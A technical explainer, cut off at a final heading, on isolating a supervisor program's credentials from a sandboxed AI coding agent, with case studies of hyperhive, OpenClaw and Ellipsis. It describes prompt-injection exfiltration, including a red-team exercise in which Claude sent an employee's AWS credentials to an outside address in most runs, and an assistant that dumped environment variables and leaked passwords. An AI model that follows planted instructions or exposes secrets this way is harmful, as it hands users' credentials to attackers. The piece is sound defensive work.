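# Keeping a Supervisor's Credentials Separate from a Sandboxed AI Agent's

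## Supervisors, sandboxed agents and the credentials each one holds

An AI coding agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, such as a shell and a file editor, and lets the model call those tools repeatedly until it finishes. Because the model chooses its commands at run time, developers often confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment such as a process jail, container or virtual machine. The *host* is the trusted machine or environment outside the sandbox. A second program, the *supervisor*, may run outside the sandbox and start, direct or monitor the agent. Both programs prove their identity to outside services with *credentials*, secrets such as API keys, access tokens and private keys. Keeping the supervisor's credentials away from the agent is a computer-security problem, and most of the ideas that apply to it are decades older than language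 models.

### Five credentials on one laptop

A developer might leave a supervisor running on a laptop. Every minute, it checks GitHub, the code-hosting service, for pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) whose automated tests have failed. When it finds one, it starts a coding agent in a container, passes in the branch and the test log, and waits for a fix. Existing tools work similarly. Bernstein, an orchestrator for coding agents, checks every 60 seconds by default for open pull requests with failing tests and starts repair attempts. Anthropic's *Preview, review, and merge with Claude Code* describes a desktop application that tracks a pull request's tests and can start work on failures automatically.

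The laptop holds at least five credentials:

| Credential | What it permits | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Sending prompts to the model provider at the developer's expense | The agent program |
| Supervisor's GitHub token | Reading pull requests and test results, perhaps posting comments | The supervisor |
| Agent's Git access | Fetching the branch and pushing a fix | The agent, unless the supervisor does the pushing |
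| Developer's SSH keys | Logging in to remote servers, pushing code by hand | The developer |
| Developer's cloud keys | Creating, changing and deleting rented machines and data | The developer |

Neither the supervisor nor the agent needs the developer's SSH and cloud keys for this job, but without a sandbox both can usually read them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) says that locally installed agents such as OpenClaw run with the full privileges of the user who launches them and have no internal boundaries between their stages. A container has its own view of the filesystem, so a program inside it can't see the keys unless someone mounts them, which is easy to do. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials.

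The model API key often starts out inside the agent's environment. In the basic setup in Anthropic's *Agent SDK* documentation, the developer puts the key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a program. The program's subprocesses normally inherit the variable, so a test script that the agent runs can read the key too.

Emdash, another desktop tool that polls test results, requires the developer to install GitHub's command-line program and log in to it, according to its *CI checks* page. Anthropic's desktop application relies on the same program. A supervisor of this kind uses the developer's GitHub login and has no identity of its own. A *supervisor credential*, by contrast, is issued for the supervisor's own work, and the agent can neither read nor use it. An *agent credential* is issued for the agent's work, whether the agent holds it or another process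 uses it on the agent's behalf. The two jobs need different *scopes*, meaning the actions and resources that a credential permits. The supervisor reads test results, possibly across many repositories, while the agent writes to one branch of one repository. A single token for both must cover everything either of them does, so it gives the agent all of the supervisor's access and gives the supervisor write access that it may never need.

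### Least privilege

Such a shared token breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

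Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* for applying the 1975 principles directly to agents. They add that a program should give up any extra right as soon as the action that required it is over. A *session token*, a credential valid for one agent run, applies the same idea to the whole run. An operator can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

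It is hard to know which permissions an agent's job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and block the rest of GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes, and by then the agent has read text that strangers may have written. A polling supervisor mostly avoids this problem because its programmer fixed its job in advance and can list the calls it makes. Least privilege is therefore easier to achieve for the supervisor credential than for the agent credential.

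### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

*Privilege separation* means splitting a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the powers held by the other part. The best-known example is OpenSSH, a free implementation of the SSH protocol for remote login. An SSH server needs a private host key to prove its identity to each client. It also has to process data from anyone on the internet who connects, before it knows who they are. When one process with superuser rights did both, a programming error in handling network data could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work as follows.

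1. For each connection the server creates a *monitor*, a process that keeps its privileges, and the monitor creates a child process.
2. The child moves into an empty directory where it cannot create files, and switches to an otherwise unused user identity. It has now lost its special rights, and it handles all the network traffic.
3. A private channel connects the two processes. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request of a specific type. The monitor checks whether the rules permit that type at the current stage, performs the operation and returns the result.
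4. To prove the server's identity, the child sends the monitor a cryptographic hash of the values that server and client have exchanged. The monitor signs it with the host key and sends back the signature. No request exists that would return the key.
5. The set of valid requests follows the progress of the login. At the start the child may ask for two things, a set of public parameters for the key exchange and the signature, and for each of them only once. Next it may ask whether a user name is valid, and after that it may submit proof such as a password. An invalid request makes the monitor terminate.
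6. Once the user has logged in, the monitor starts a new child with that user's ordinary privileges and accepts a different, short list of requests, such as opening a terminal.

The split slowed login without compression only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. It changed about 2% of the existing source lines and added roughly three thousand new ones. Counting third-party libraries, about two thirds of the code then ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues infer that two thirds of future errors would not lead to extra privileges, but they call this a rough estimate because it assumes that errors are spread evenly. Past flaws are stronger evidence, since several of them would not have given an attacker superuser rights under the new design. One of these was in the external compression library zlib, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

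A sandboxed coding agent resembles OpenSSH's child process in that it takes in text and code from outside and may come under someone else's control. But the child needs only a handful of operations that its programmers knew beforehand, whereas a coding agent may have reason to call a large part of GitHub's interface. OpenSSH's privileged monitor exists to serve the child, and it must use the host key at the child's request or nobody can log in. A supervisor, by contrast, has its own work and doesn't need to use its token for any request from the agent, so an operator can separate the agent from the supervisor's credential more completely than OpenSSH can separate the child from the host key.

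Recent papers also use "privilege separation" for a split between two language-model agents. In the designs that *Twin Agent* (2026) reviews, one agent may take high-impact actions but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but cannot take such actions. This split is about what each model reads, whereas OpenSSH's is about which process holds the secret, and it works even if an attacker fully controls the exposed process.

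### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named the problem in 1988, using an example from the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy blamed the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", its own permissions and its user's, which it could not keep separate. Hardy proposed using *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise its use. A user who wanted debugging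 output would pass the compiler a ticket for the destination, and could only pass a ticket that the user already had.

Language-model agents have a worse form of the same problem. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies a coding agent's two masters as the operator who installed it and whatever outside material it last retrieved. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue. On that view, a designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every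 tool the agent has, and should limit those tools with deterministic code.

The supervisor can also become a confused deputy. If it reads the agent's report and then pushes, comments or merges with its own token, a hijacked agent can influence how the supervisor uses that token without having access to it. One defence is the *staged write*, in which the agent proposes a change as data and a separate component checks the proposal and carries it out. simug, a local orchestrator for OpenAI's Codex agent, works this way. Codex edits files and emits structured output, and only the orchestrator pushes code or posts comments, after validating that output. GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* describes a similar contract called Safe Outputs, in which the developer lists in advance what an agent may produce. How much a staged write protects depends on the check, since a component that carries out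 every proposal can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler.

### Holding a credential and using one

Many current products let an agent use a service without holding the secret, usually through a *credential proxy*, a process outside the agent's reach that adds the real credential to outgoing requests. The agent holds a *placeholder*, a worthless value for programs that won't start without a token. Docker's *Manage credentials* page describes a scheme in which the placeholder can simply be the text "proxy-managed". Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, sets the GitHub token inside the sandbox to "dummy", and a proxy replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests. The real credential may be kept in a *vault*, a store that releases secrets only to authorised components. The proxy can also enforce an *egress allowlist*, the list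 of network destinations that the sandbox may contact.

These methods prevent the real token from being copied. If an attacker takes over the agent and sends everything in the container to an outside server, they get only a placeholder. A stolen token works from any machine the service accepts, with its full scope, until it expires or someone revokes it.

Keeping credentials in a proxy does not prevent misuse while the agent is running. The proxy adds the credential to any request that comes from the sandbox and matches a configured service, and a hijacked agent's requests meet both conditions. Docker says that with its GitHub setup the agent can create pull requests, open issues and comment just as it would from the host. Infisical, a secrets manager with a similar proxy, notes in its documentation that a command sends only the placeholder and GitHub "still answers as you". This is convenient,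 as both companies intend, but it also lets a compromised agent read every private repository the token covers, or delete a branch, in a single run. An allowlist limits where the agent can send data, though Anthropic cautions that the agent can still send it to any domain on the list. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which tested a commercial vault, likewise concludes that once reusable credentials are out of the agent's hands, the remaining risk lies in matters such as least privilege and the authorisation of each action.

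OpenSSH has this limit too. An attacker who controls the child process cannot obtain the host key, but can request a signature and get one. OpenSSH protects against misuse by permitting only a short list of requests and only one signature before login. A credential proxy that forwards any request to GitHub keeps the credential from the agent, but does not limit the requests the agent can make with it.

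Three questions bring out the difference in any particular system:

1. Who can read the credential?
2. Who can cause its use?
3. For what?

If the agent's Git token on the laptop is in an environment variable, the agent and the programs it starts can read it and use it for anything within its scope. If the developer moves the token behind a proxy, nothing in the container can read it, but any program there that can reach the proxy can still have the proxy use it for any request the proxy forwards. With a staged write, the agent can only propose a push, which goes through only if it is of a kind the checking component accepts. Only the supervisor should be able to read and use its own token, and only for the few calls its job involves.

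### The threat model

A *compromised agent* is one that acts against its operator's wishes because of planted instructions, malicious code (in a software package it installed, for example) or its own misbehaviour. Whatever the cause, the safe assumption is that the agent can run arbitrary code inside the sandbox, read everything there and send any request the network rules allow. Under this assumption, a system prompt telling the model to keep a secret gives the secret no protection.

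The model also assumes that the sandbox holds, unless a particular case gives reason to think otherwise. Provos and colleagues likewise assumed that the attacker has complete control of the child process and that the operating system's call interface is sound. The second assumption is safer for some sandboxes than for others. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes a stronger boundary, though Anthropic notes that its security then depends on the hypervisor and the device-emulation code. The open-source tool gVisor is a middle option that intercepts a container's system calls before they reach the host kernel.

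Even when a sandbox's isolation holds, it does not control what the operator passes through it. Mounted directories, environment variables, sockets and proxies are all deliberate openings, as are the files and messages that the agent produces and a program on the host later reads. An agent can find a cloud key in a mounted project folder without escaping the sandbox. This separation also depends on a trustworthy host, because an attacker who controls the laptop can reach both the supervisor's token and the proxy's secrets, however well the developer has separated them from the agent.

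## What a compromised agent can reach when secrets share its environment

Linux and macOS grant most access by user account. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks which user the program runs as. The developer's editor, the supervisor and an agent that has just followed a stranger's instructions all get the same access if they run under the same account, so an unsandboxed agent can usually read the developer's SSH and cloud keys. Secrets can be found in files, in processes and at network addresses. A sandbox can hide all three from the agent, but hiding one doesn't hide the others.

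### Environment variables and /proc

If a supervisor keeps its GitHub token in an environment variable and launches the agent directly in a process jail, the agent inherits the token unless the supervisor's programmer builds a fresh environment for it. A container starts with only the variables that its image and launch settings name, so an agent in a container gets the token only if someone passes it in. Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos* describes environment variables as convenient for managing secrets but not secure, partly because the values stay in memory for as long as the program runs.

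Deleting the variable after startup gives only limited protection. On Linux, the file /proc/[pid]/environ holds the environment that a process started with. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, the file does not change when the process later modifies its variables in the usual ways. The kernel generally lets another process read the file if both run under the same user and group. An agent that shares the developer's account, in a jail that leaves /proc visible, can therefore read the supervisor's startup environment even if the supervisor passed none of those variables to the agent.

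Running the supervisor under its own user account would stop this. So would giving the container a separate process namespace, because the host's processes then don't appear in the container's /proc. A process can also protect itself by turning off its "dumpable" attribute, which makes root the owner of its /proc files, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual.

derio-net's *Git Credentials Without a Shell* describes a setup that depends on the kernel's same-user rule. It concerns a pod, the unit in which the cluster manager Kubernetes runs containers. Kubernetes gives the GitHub token to the container's first process as an environment variable. Anyone who logs in over SSH gets a shell without the token, because OpenSSH builds a fresh environment for each session. The blogger had been copying the token back into each interactive shell, but the Git panel in the VS Code editor didn't load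 that shell's startup file and failed to log in. The solution was a credential helper, a small command that Git runs when it needs a password, which takes the token from the first process's /proc entry. The helper can do this because the first process and the account named "claude" both have user ID 1000.

Keeping the token out of the shell doesn't protect it from the agent, because any program running as user 1000 can retrieve it the same way the helper does. The post correctly argues that the helper is still safer than exporting the token to every shell, since other users on the host can't read the token, no plaintext file is written to disk, and there are fewer places for it to leak from. The post also warns that the helper breaks if the container's first process runs as root and drops privileges only for the processes it starts. An operator who wants to keep the token from the agent needs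 that separation, and the root process must also remove the token from the agent's environment before starting it.

Separating secrets by user account requires at least two users, and some sandboxes have only one. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs customers' agents in a service called AgentCore, which gives each session its own small virtual machine. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* says that permission checks on persistent files there always succeed because the agent is the machine's only user. A secret that the agent must not read therefore has to stay outside the machine.

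### Credential files and mounted home directories

Command-line tools tend to save logins in the user's home directory, in hidden files and folders known as dotfiles. AWS's tool keeps keys in a file called credentials, and SSH keeps private keys in a separate folder. File permissions usually stop other users from reading these files, but they don't stop an agent that the owner launches, because it runs under the owner's account.

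Developers mount the home directory in a container because the agent's tools need a Git identity or package registry settings, although mounting those few files would be enough. A process running as root or under the developer's user ID can then usually read the files in that directory, because it passes the kernel's ordinary permission checks. A read-only mount prevents the process from changing the files but not from copying them.

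Some sandboxes leave files readable by design. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that permits reads, confines writes to the working folder and denies network access by default. An agent in such a sandbox may be able to read a key in the home directory, but the network rule keeps it from sending the key out.

An agent that can read a credentials file and reach the network can be tricked into leaking the credentials, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt with a casual request to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 runs.

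Anthropic's models resist planted instructions fairly well on other tests. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single try in one prompt-injection benchmark, and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive tries. Its model-level defences, which include training and classifiers that screen the agent's actions, are based on the user's intent. An instruction in a web page to send off a key conflicts with the user's request, and a classifier can look for that conflict. In the exercise there was no such conflict, because the user had typed the instruction and sending the file was part of the task. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

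The 25 runs all used one prompt, so they don't establish a general success rate for such attacks, but they do show that a defence can work well against one kind of injection and hardly at all against another. Asking the user to approve each action is unlikely to stop the attacks that get through, because the user in this case had already been fooled and Claude Code's users approve about 93% of permission requests. The company concludes that only the environment can stop this kind of theft, through network rules that block the transfer whatever its purpose and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

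An attack can reach secrets without involving the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file could define a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The fix was to wait for the user's approval before reading project settings. On an ordinary laptop, code that runs this way can open the developer's credential files, and a classifier that monitors the model's behaviour won't detect it.

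### Secrets in the project folder

The agent needs the project folder to do its work, so the folder can't be hidden from it. Git stores the address of each remote, the server copy of a repository, in a configuration file inside the repository. If someone cloned the project using an address with a token in it, that file contains the token in plain text, and any sandbox that includes the folder also includes the token. Keeping the token out of the address prevents this. For instance, a process outside the sandbox can authenticate to the server instead.

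Coding agents can also put secrets in the folder themselves. Claude Code asks before it runs an unfamiliar shell command. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), when a developer permanently allows a command, the program saves its exact text, including any password, in a hidden file. On ironPeak, a security professional describes committing such a file, which contained database passwords and API keys, to a repository.

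The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public GitHub repositories, and 1,122 public copies of Claude Code's approvals file exposed secrets, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that other credentials were in Git history, the settings file that teams share and saved agent transcripts. Telling Git to ignore the approvals file keeps it from being published, but the file stays in the folder, where the next agent to work there can read it.

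### Output and logs

The process that starts a program controls where its printed output goes. When an agent runs a tool, the output usually goes back to the agent program, which adds it to the model's *context*, the material the model works from. If a tool prints a secret, no permission check happens at this point, because the tool already had the right to read it.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. A skill is an add-on for an agent, containing written instructions for the model and often scripts for it to run. Skills commonly run on the user's machine with all the access of the agent that loads them. The study randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP as of 12 February 2026.

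1. Keyword searches and analysis of the text and code reduced the sample to 3,156 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in a Docker container holding fake credentials. Every fake carried a marker that tied any leak to a particular skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with a planted instruction to reveal the secrets.
3. Three reviewers compared the behaviour of the 1,427 suspicious skills with what their documentation promised. They cleared 907 that sent credentials only where their declared purpose required.

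That left 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The reviewers judged 437 of the skills careless and 83 malicious. The careless ones accounted for 1,371 issues:

| Where the secret leaked | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Console logs, debug output and API responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Source code, documentation or configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Command-line arguments, process parameters and URLs | 110 | 77 |
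| Shell history, temporary files, caches and Git configuration | 5 | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row. The malicious skills produced the other 337 issues, most of them remote-control code (176) or disguised code (116). Only 28 were direct credential theft and 12 were data exfiltration, so the study's total covers more than leaked credentials in the narrow sense.

Debugging statements cause most of the careless leaks. One skill for Google's office software printed both of the user's access tokens. Printing them is mostly harmless in a developer's own terminal, but inside an agent it puts them into the model's context, where an attacker can later extract them with a planted instruction. Passing a token as a command-line argument is a less obvious risk. Linux by default lets every user on a machine see the arguments of every process, so the token has less protection than it would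 in an environment variable.

Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable because those skills exposed a credential while running normally. This definition is broad, since a token in the model's context has reached the model provider and perhaps a transcript, but not yet an attacker. However, the study may have missed some leaks because it dropped skills with no matching keywords before running anything.

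These leaks can happen without an attacker. An agent looking for one setting will often print the whole file or list every variable, since that takes one command and usually answers the question. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords. According to the article's headline, this happened in ten sessions, which suggests a habit.

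A small test by the blogger Roleke supports the same conclusion. Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects, asked coding agents to look around and help with setup, and recorded everything they sent to the model providers. Every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. Roleke's prompt encouraged the agents to open configuration files, so the result is weak evidence about tasks unrelated to setup.

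Output filters can remove secrets whose format they recognise. Putting only placeholders in the agent's environment is a stronger protection, because printing the whole environment then reveals no real secrets.

Once a secret is in the conversation, logging can expose it to people who never had access to the original. AWS (2026) disclosed that two versions of its AgentCore developer kit wrote complete, unmasked prompts and responses to the customer's monitoring logs. Any user in the customer's account with permission to read those logs could see them. A later version fixed the flaw, and AWS told customers to review the old logs and purge sensitive content.

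### The container-control socket

Docker's command-line tool passes most of its work to a background service, the daemon, through a socket that appears as a file in the filesystem. The daemon normally runs as root on the host. The kernel checks whether a process may open the socket, and in a standard installation the daemon then carries out requests from any process that passes this check.

Developers sometimes mount the container daemon's socket in an agent's container so that the agent can build images or start a test database. The agent then has roughly the power of root on the host, because it can have the daemon create containers with access to the host's files. It can also inspect the launch settings of existing containers, including their environment variables. Moving the supervisor to its own container doesn't protect its credentials if the agent can query the daemon that runs both.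 Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help either, since a program can still connect and send requests.

The effective safeguard is keeping the host daemon's socket out of the sandbox. An agent that has to run containers can use its own daemon inside a virtual machine, which confines root access to that machine.

### Cloud instance metadata

A machine rented from a cloud provider may have no credential file. Instead, software on it contacts the *metadata service*, a network address that only the machine can reach, and receives temporary credentials for a *role*, a set of permissions that the operator attached to the machine. File permissions don't restrict this access because it is a network request. packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes AWS's documentation, which warns that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the data. A newer version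 of the service adds a step that defeats some forged requests, but code already running on the machine can complete that step.

AgentCore works in a similar way. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that any code inside the virtual machine can obtain the attached role's credentials in any network mode. Cutting the sandbox off from the internet therefore doesn't stop the agent from reading them. On an ordinary rented machine, an operator can block the metadata address for the agent's processes, but in AgentCore the dependable choices are to attach no role or one with very few permissions.

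On 28 September 2026 the security company BeyondTrust published details of a flaw in AWS's Python developer kit. The flaw was in a function that installs packages in Code Interpreter, AgentCore's sandbox for running code. The function did not check package names strictly enough, so a malicious name could run commands in the sandbox. The researchers used this to read the temporary credentials of the role attached to the sandbox, without breaking the virtual machine's isolation. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for the exposure: input that an attacker could influence had to reach the function, the developer kit had to be a vulnerable version, and the customer had to have created a custom Code Interpreter with a role attached.

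AWS needed two attempts to fix the flaw. Its June bulletin, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), covers versions 1.1.3 up to 1.6.1. Version 1.6.1 replaced an incomplete list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust found a way past that rule as well. AWS's July bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), lists every version before 1.18.1 as affected. According to Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026), the final fix makes the system treat each package name purely as text. AWS also told customers who could not upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function.

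How far an attacker could get depended on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust advised customers to attach no role to code that doesn't need AWS, and noted that misuse of the credentials could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs. The policies that AWS's AgentCore command-line tool generates are convenient, but AWS warns that they grant broad access and are unsuitable for production.

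According to AWS's security blog, an AgentCore role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and customers cannot narrow them for a single invocation in the runtime's settings. The blog suggests that the agent request further temporary credentials with tighter limits. This reduces the harm from a mistake, but a compromised agent can still use the full role by returning to the metadata service. Limits that a compromised agent cannot bypass must come from outside its machine. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026.

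### A broad token and a one-hour token

The harm from a readable secret depends heavily on what it gives access to. Suppose the developer from the laptop example has a GitHub token with no expiry date that covers all 30 repositories the developer can write to. An agent starts work on one repository at 10:00. At 10:20 malicious code in a package copies the token to an outside server, and nobody notices for three days. The developer could instead have used a token issued at 10:00 for that repository alone and valid for one hour.

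| | Developer's broad token | One-hour token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Resources reached | All 30 repositories, private ones included | One repository, with only the permissions chosen at issue |
| Duration after the theft | 72 hours, and longer if nobody notices | 40 minutes |
| Revocation | The developer must delete the token, which also breaks every other tool that uses it | The token expires by itself, and the operator can cancel it sooner without affecting the developer's login |

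Against an automated thief, the token's narrower scope limits the damage more than its short lifetime does. A script can copy a repository in seconds, so 40 minutes is enough to take the one the token covers, but the token can't reach the other 29. Letting the token expire or revoking it doesn't recall a copy or undo a malicious commit.

The short lifetime matters more when someone finds the token later, in a log, a transcript or an old commit. Developers often respond to a leaked secret by deleting it from the file, but the secret stays valid and copies may remain elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from their skills' repositories survived in more than 50 independent forks (copies made by other people). A one-hour token in any of those forks would have expired by the time anyone looked for it.

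This assumes that the agent cannot get another token. If the sandbox also contains the key used to issue short-lived tokens, a compromised agent can request a new one every hour, perhaps for other repositories. The supervisor or another process on the host should therefore hold that key. The cloud metadata service creates the same problem because, although each set of credentials expires, malicious code can get new ones for as long as it runs on the machine.

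## A supervisor that polls GitHub with its own token

A supervisor that only reads pull requests and test results has no reason to share a token with an agent that pushes code, but in hyperhive the poller and the agent use the same one. By contrast, OpenClaw keeps one kind of GitHub connection away from the agent's shell, and Ellipsis clones code with a credential that never enters the sandbox.

### hyperhive's shared token

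hyperhive runs a group of agents, each in its own container. According to hyperhive's *GitHub accounts*, an operator gives an agent access to GitHub by pasting a *personal access token*, a credential tied to one GitHub account, into a dashboard. A privileged helper then writes the token to a file in the agent's state directory. Three programs in the container read that file: a wrapper around GitHub's command-line tool, a helper that supplies Git's password, and a poller that hyperhive's developers added on 31 July 2026. About once a minute the poller asks GitHub for unread notifications and turns each one into a to-do item for the agent.

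In hyperhive's source code, the poller runs inside the sandbox under the agent's user account, so it isn't a supervisor in the strict sense. The token file has mode 0600, which lets only the owner read it, but the owner is the agent. The agent can also become root in its container without a password. Any program it starts can therefore read the token, stop the poller or send false items to the socket that collects the to-do list. The developers made the poller a separate program so that an operator can leave it out of an installation, but the agent can still read the token wherever the poller is installed.

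hyperhive's developers chose this design deliberately. They treat the container as the boundary that matters and write that isolating credentials from the agent is "not a goal". They tell operators to assume that the agent will do the worst it can with everything in reach, and to limit the damage through the token's scope. On hyperhive's internal code server, branch protection stops an agent from merging its own pull requests. On GitHub, hyperhive sets up no such protection and doesn't narrow the scope of the operator's token. This is consistent if the poller only delivers GitHub updates to the agent. It would be unsuitable for a program meant to monitor the agent, because whoever controls the agent also controls the poller.

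### OpenClaw's separate connection

OpenClaw has a host process, the Gateway, that can hold several GitHub identities. Without GitHub settings, OpenClaw doesn't separate the agent's credentials from the Gateway's for commands that run on the host. OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains that the agent's local tools then use the token in the Gateway's environment or, if there isn't one, the login that GitHub's command-line tool has saved for the host user.

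An administrator can instead set up a managed identity for agents. Just before each command starts, the Gateway reads the managed token from a private profile, puts it in that command's environment and clears the other GitHub token variables. The token stays out of configuration, logs, command arguments and transcripts, but the command can read it. A person can also add a personal connection, which the Gateway uses only to publish work, and only when that person selects it. The personal connection never changes the credentials in the agent's shell.

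OpenClaw's developers warn that managed profiles do not protect against a hostile process running under the same operating-system account. The warning presumably also applies to the personal connection, since the Gateway has to store it somewhere. If the agent may be hostile, the developers recommend a sandbox, a dedicated user or a dedicated host.

A sandboxed agent gets none of the managed credentials by default. An operator can mount an agent's managed profile in its sandbox, but OpenClaw's security audit then reports a warning for that agent, because code in the sandbox can read and use the token. OpenClaw's cloud workers receive the shared identity regardless of this setting.

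A sandboxed agent without a token can still ask the Gateway to publish its work. The Gateway checks the request, pushes the branch and opens the pull request, which makes this a staged write. Some permitted requests are very narrow. For example, when the agent requests another automated review, the Gateway posts a comment whose text the agent can't change.

The Gateway also refuses to publish changes to the repository's GitHub Actions workflow files, which define automated jobs, unless the person who asked has full operator rights. OpenClaw's developers point out that this check doesn't cover the scripts that workflows often run from the pull request's branch. If that branch is in the main repository, those scripts run with the repository's secrets. The developers recommend publishing to a fork, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from ordinary pull-request workflows that a fork triggers.

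### Ellipsis's two credentials

Ellipsis is a hosted service that runs each agent session in a cloud sandbox. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes two GitHub credentials. Ellipsis uses the first, which never enters the sandbox, to check out the repositories before the agent starts. The agent holds the second, a real token that lasts one hour, covers only the repositories in that sandbox, and belongs to that session alone. According to Ellipsis' *Limit access to your repositories*, the company revokes a session's GitHub credentials when it tears down the sandbox.

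By default, the agent's token has every permission the customer granted to Ellipsis on those repositories, but the customer can narrow these permissions in a configuration file. In one of the company's examples, an agent rewrites pull request descriptions with a token that can only read code and edit pull requests. GitHub enforces this limit, so nothing in that sandbox can use the token to push code, even if the agent is compromised.

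Separate cloning also lets the agent read code that it can't change with its own token. In another example, Ellipsis clones an API repository and a documentation repository, but the agent's token lets it push only to the documentation.

| System | Credential that watches or clones | Can the agent read it? | What the agent can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| hyperhive | Personal token in the agent's state directory | Yes | The same token |
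| OpenClaw, commands on the host | Gateway's own login or a managed profile | Yes, if it runs unrestricted under the same account | That login or profile |
| OpenClaw, default sandbox | Gateway's connections | No | Publishing requests that the Gateway checks |
| Ellipsis | Clone credential outside the sandbox | No | One-hour token for the session's repositories |

OpenClaw's default sandbox and Ellipsis come closest to what the developer with the laptop needs, but neither is built around a small, read-only program with its own identity. The developer has to put that together, starting by choosing a token.

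### Token types and the notifications endpoint

GitHub's notifications endpoint is convenient to poll because one request covers every repository that an account follows. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for notifications* lists only the *classic* personal access token as working there. As of July 2026, the endpoint didn't accept the newer *fine-grained* personal tokens or either kind of GitHub App token.

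A classic token's scopes apply to everything its account can reach. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, each fine-grained token covers the resources of a single user or organisation, and its creator can restrict it further to chosen repositories and specific permissions. A supervisor that polls notifications therefore has to use the broader classic token.

Polling GitHub with a separate token does little harm if only the supervisor uses that token. The token then needs only the "notifications" scope, which gives no access to code. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, this scope permits marking threads as read and unfollowing repositories, as well as reading notifications. Someone who stole the token could therefore hide events from the supervisor.

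The harm is greater if the agent shares the token, as in hyperhive, because the token must then also push code. Pushing to a private repository requires the classic "repo" scope, which covers every repository the account can write to. hyperhive's developers advise operators to limit the token to the repositories the agent needs, but a classic token can't be limited that way. The operator has to limit the account's access instead, by using a dedicated bot account (which the developers also recommend) and adding it to only those repositories.

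The documentation is also inconsistent about scopes. GitHub's page lists either "notifications" or "repo" as sufficient for this endpoint, but hyperhive's developers say that a token with only "repo" can't read notifications. Operators should test the token they plan to use, because hyperhive's poller only logs a refusal and gives no further warning.

Notifications don't work well for the laptop example anyway. GitHub notifies an account about automated tests only for workflow runs that the account itself triggered, so a bot account would miss most failures. The supervisor should instead request pull requests and test results from named repositories, which it can do with a narrower token.

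### How a GitHub App gets its tokens

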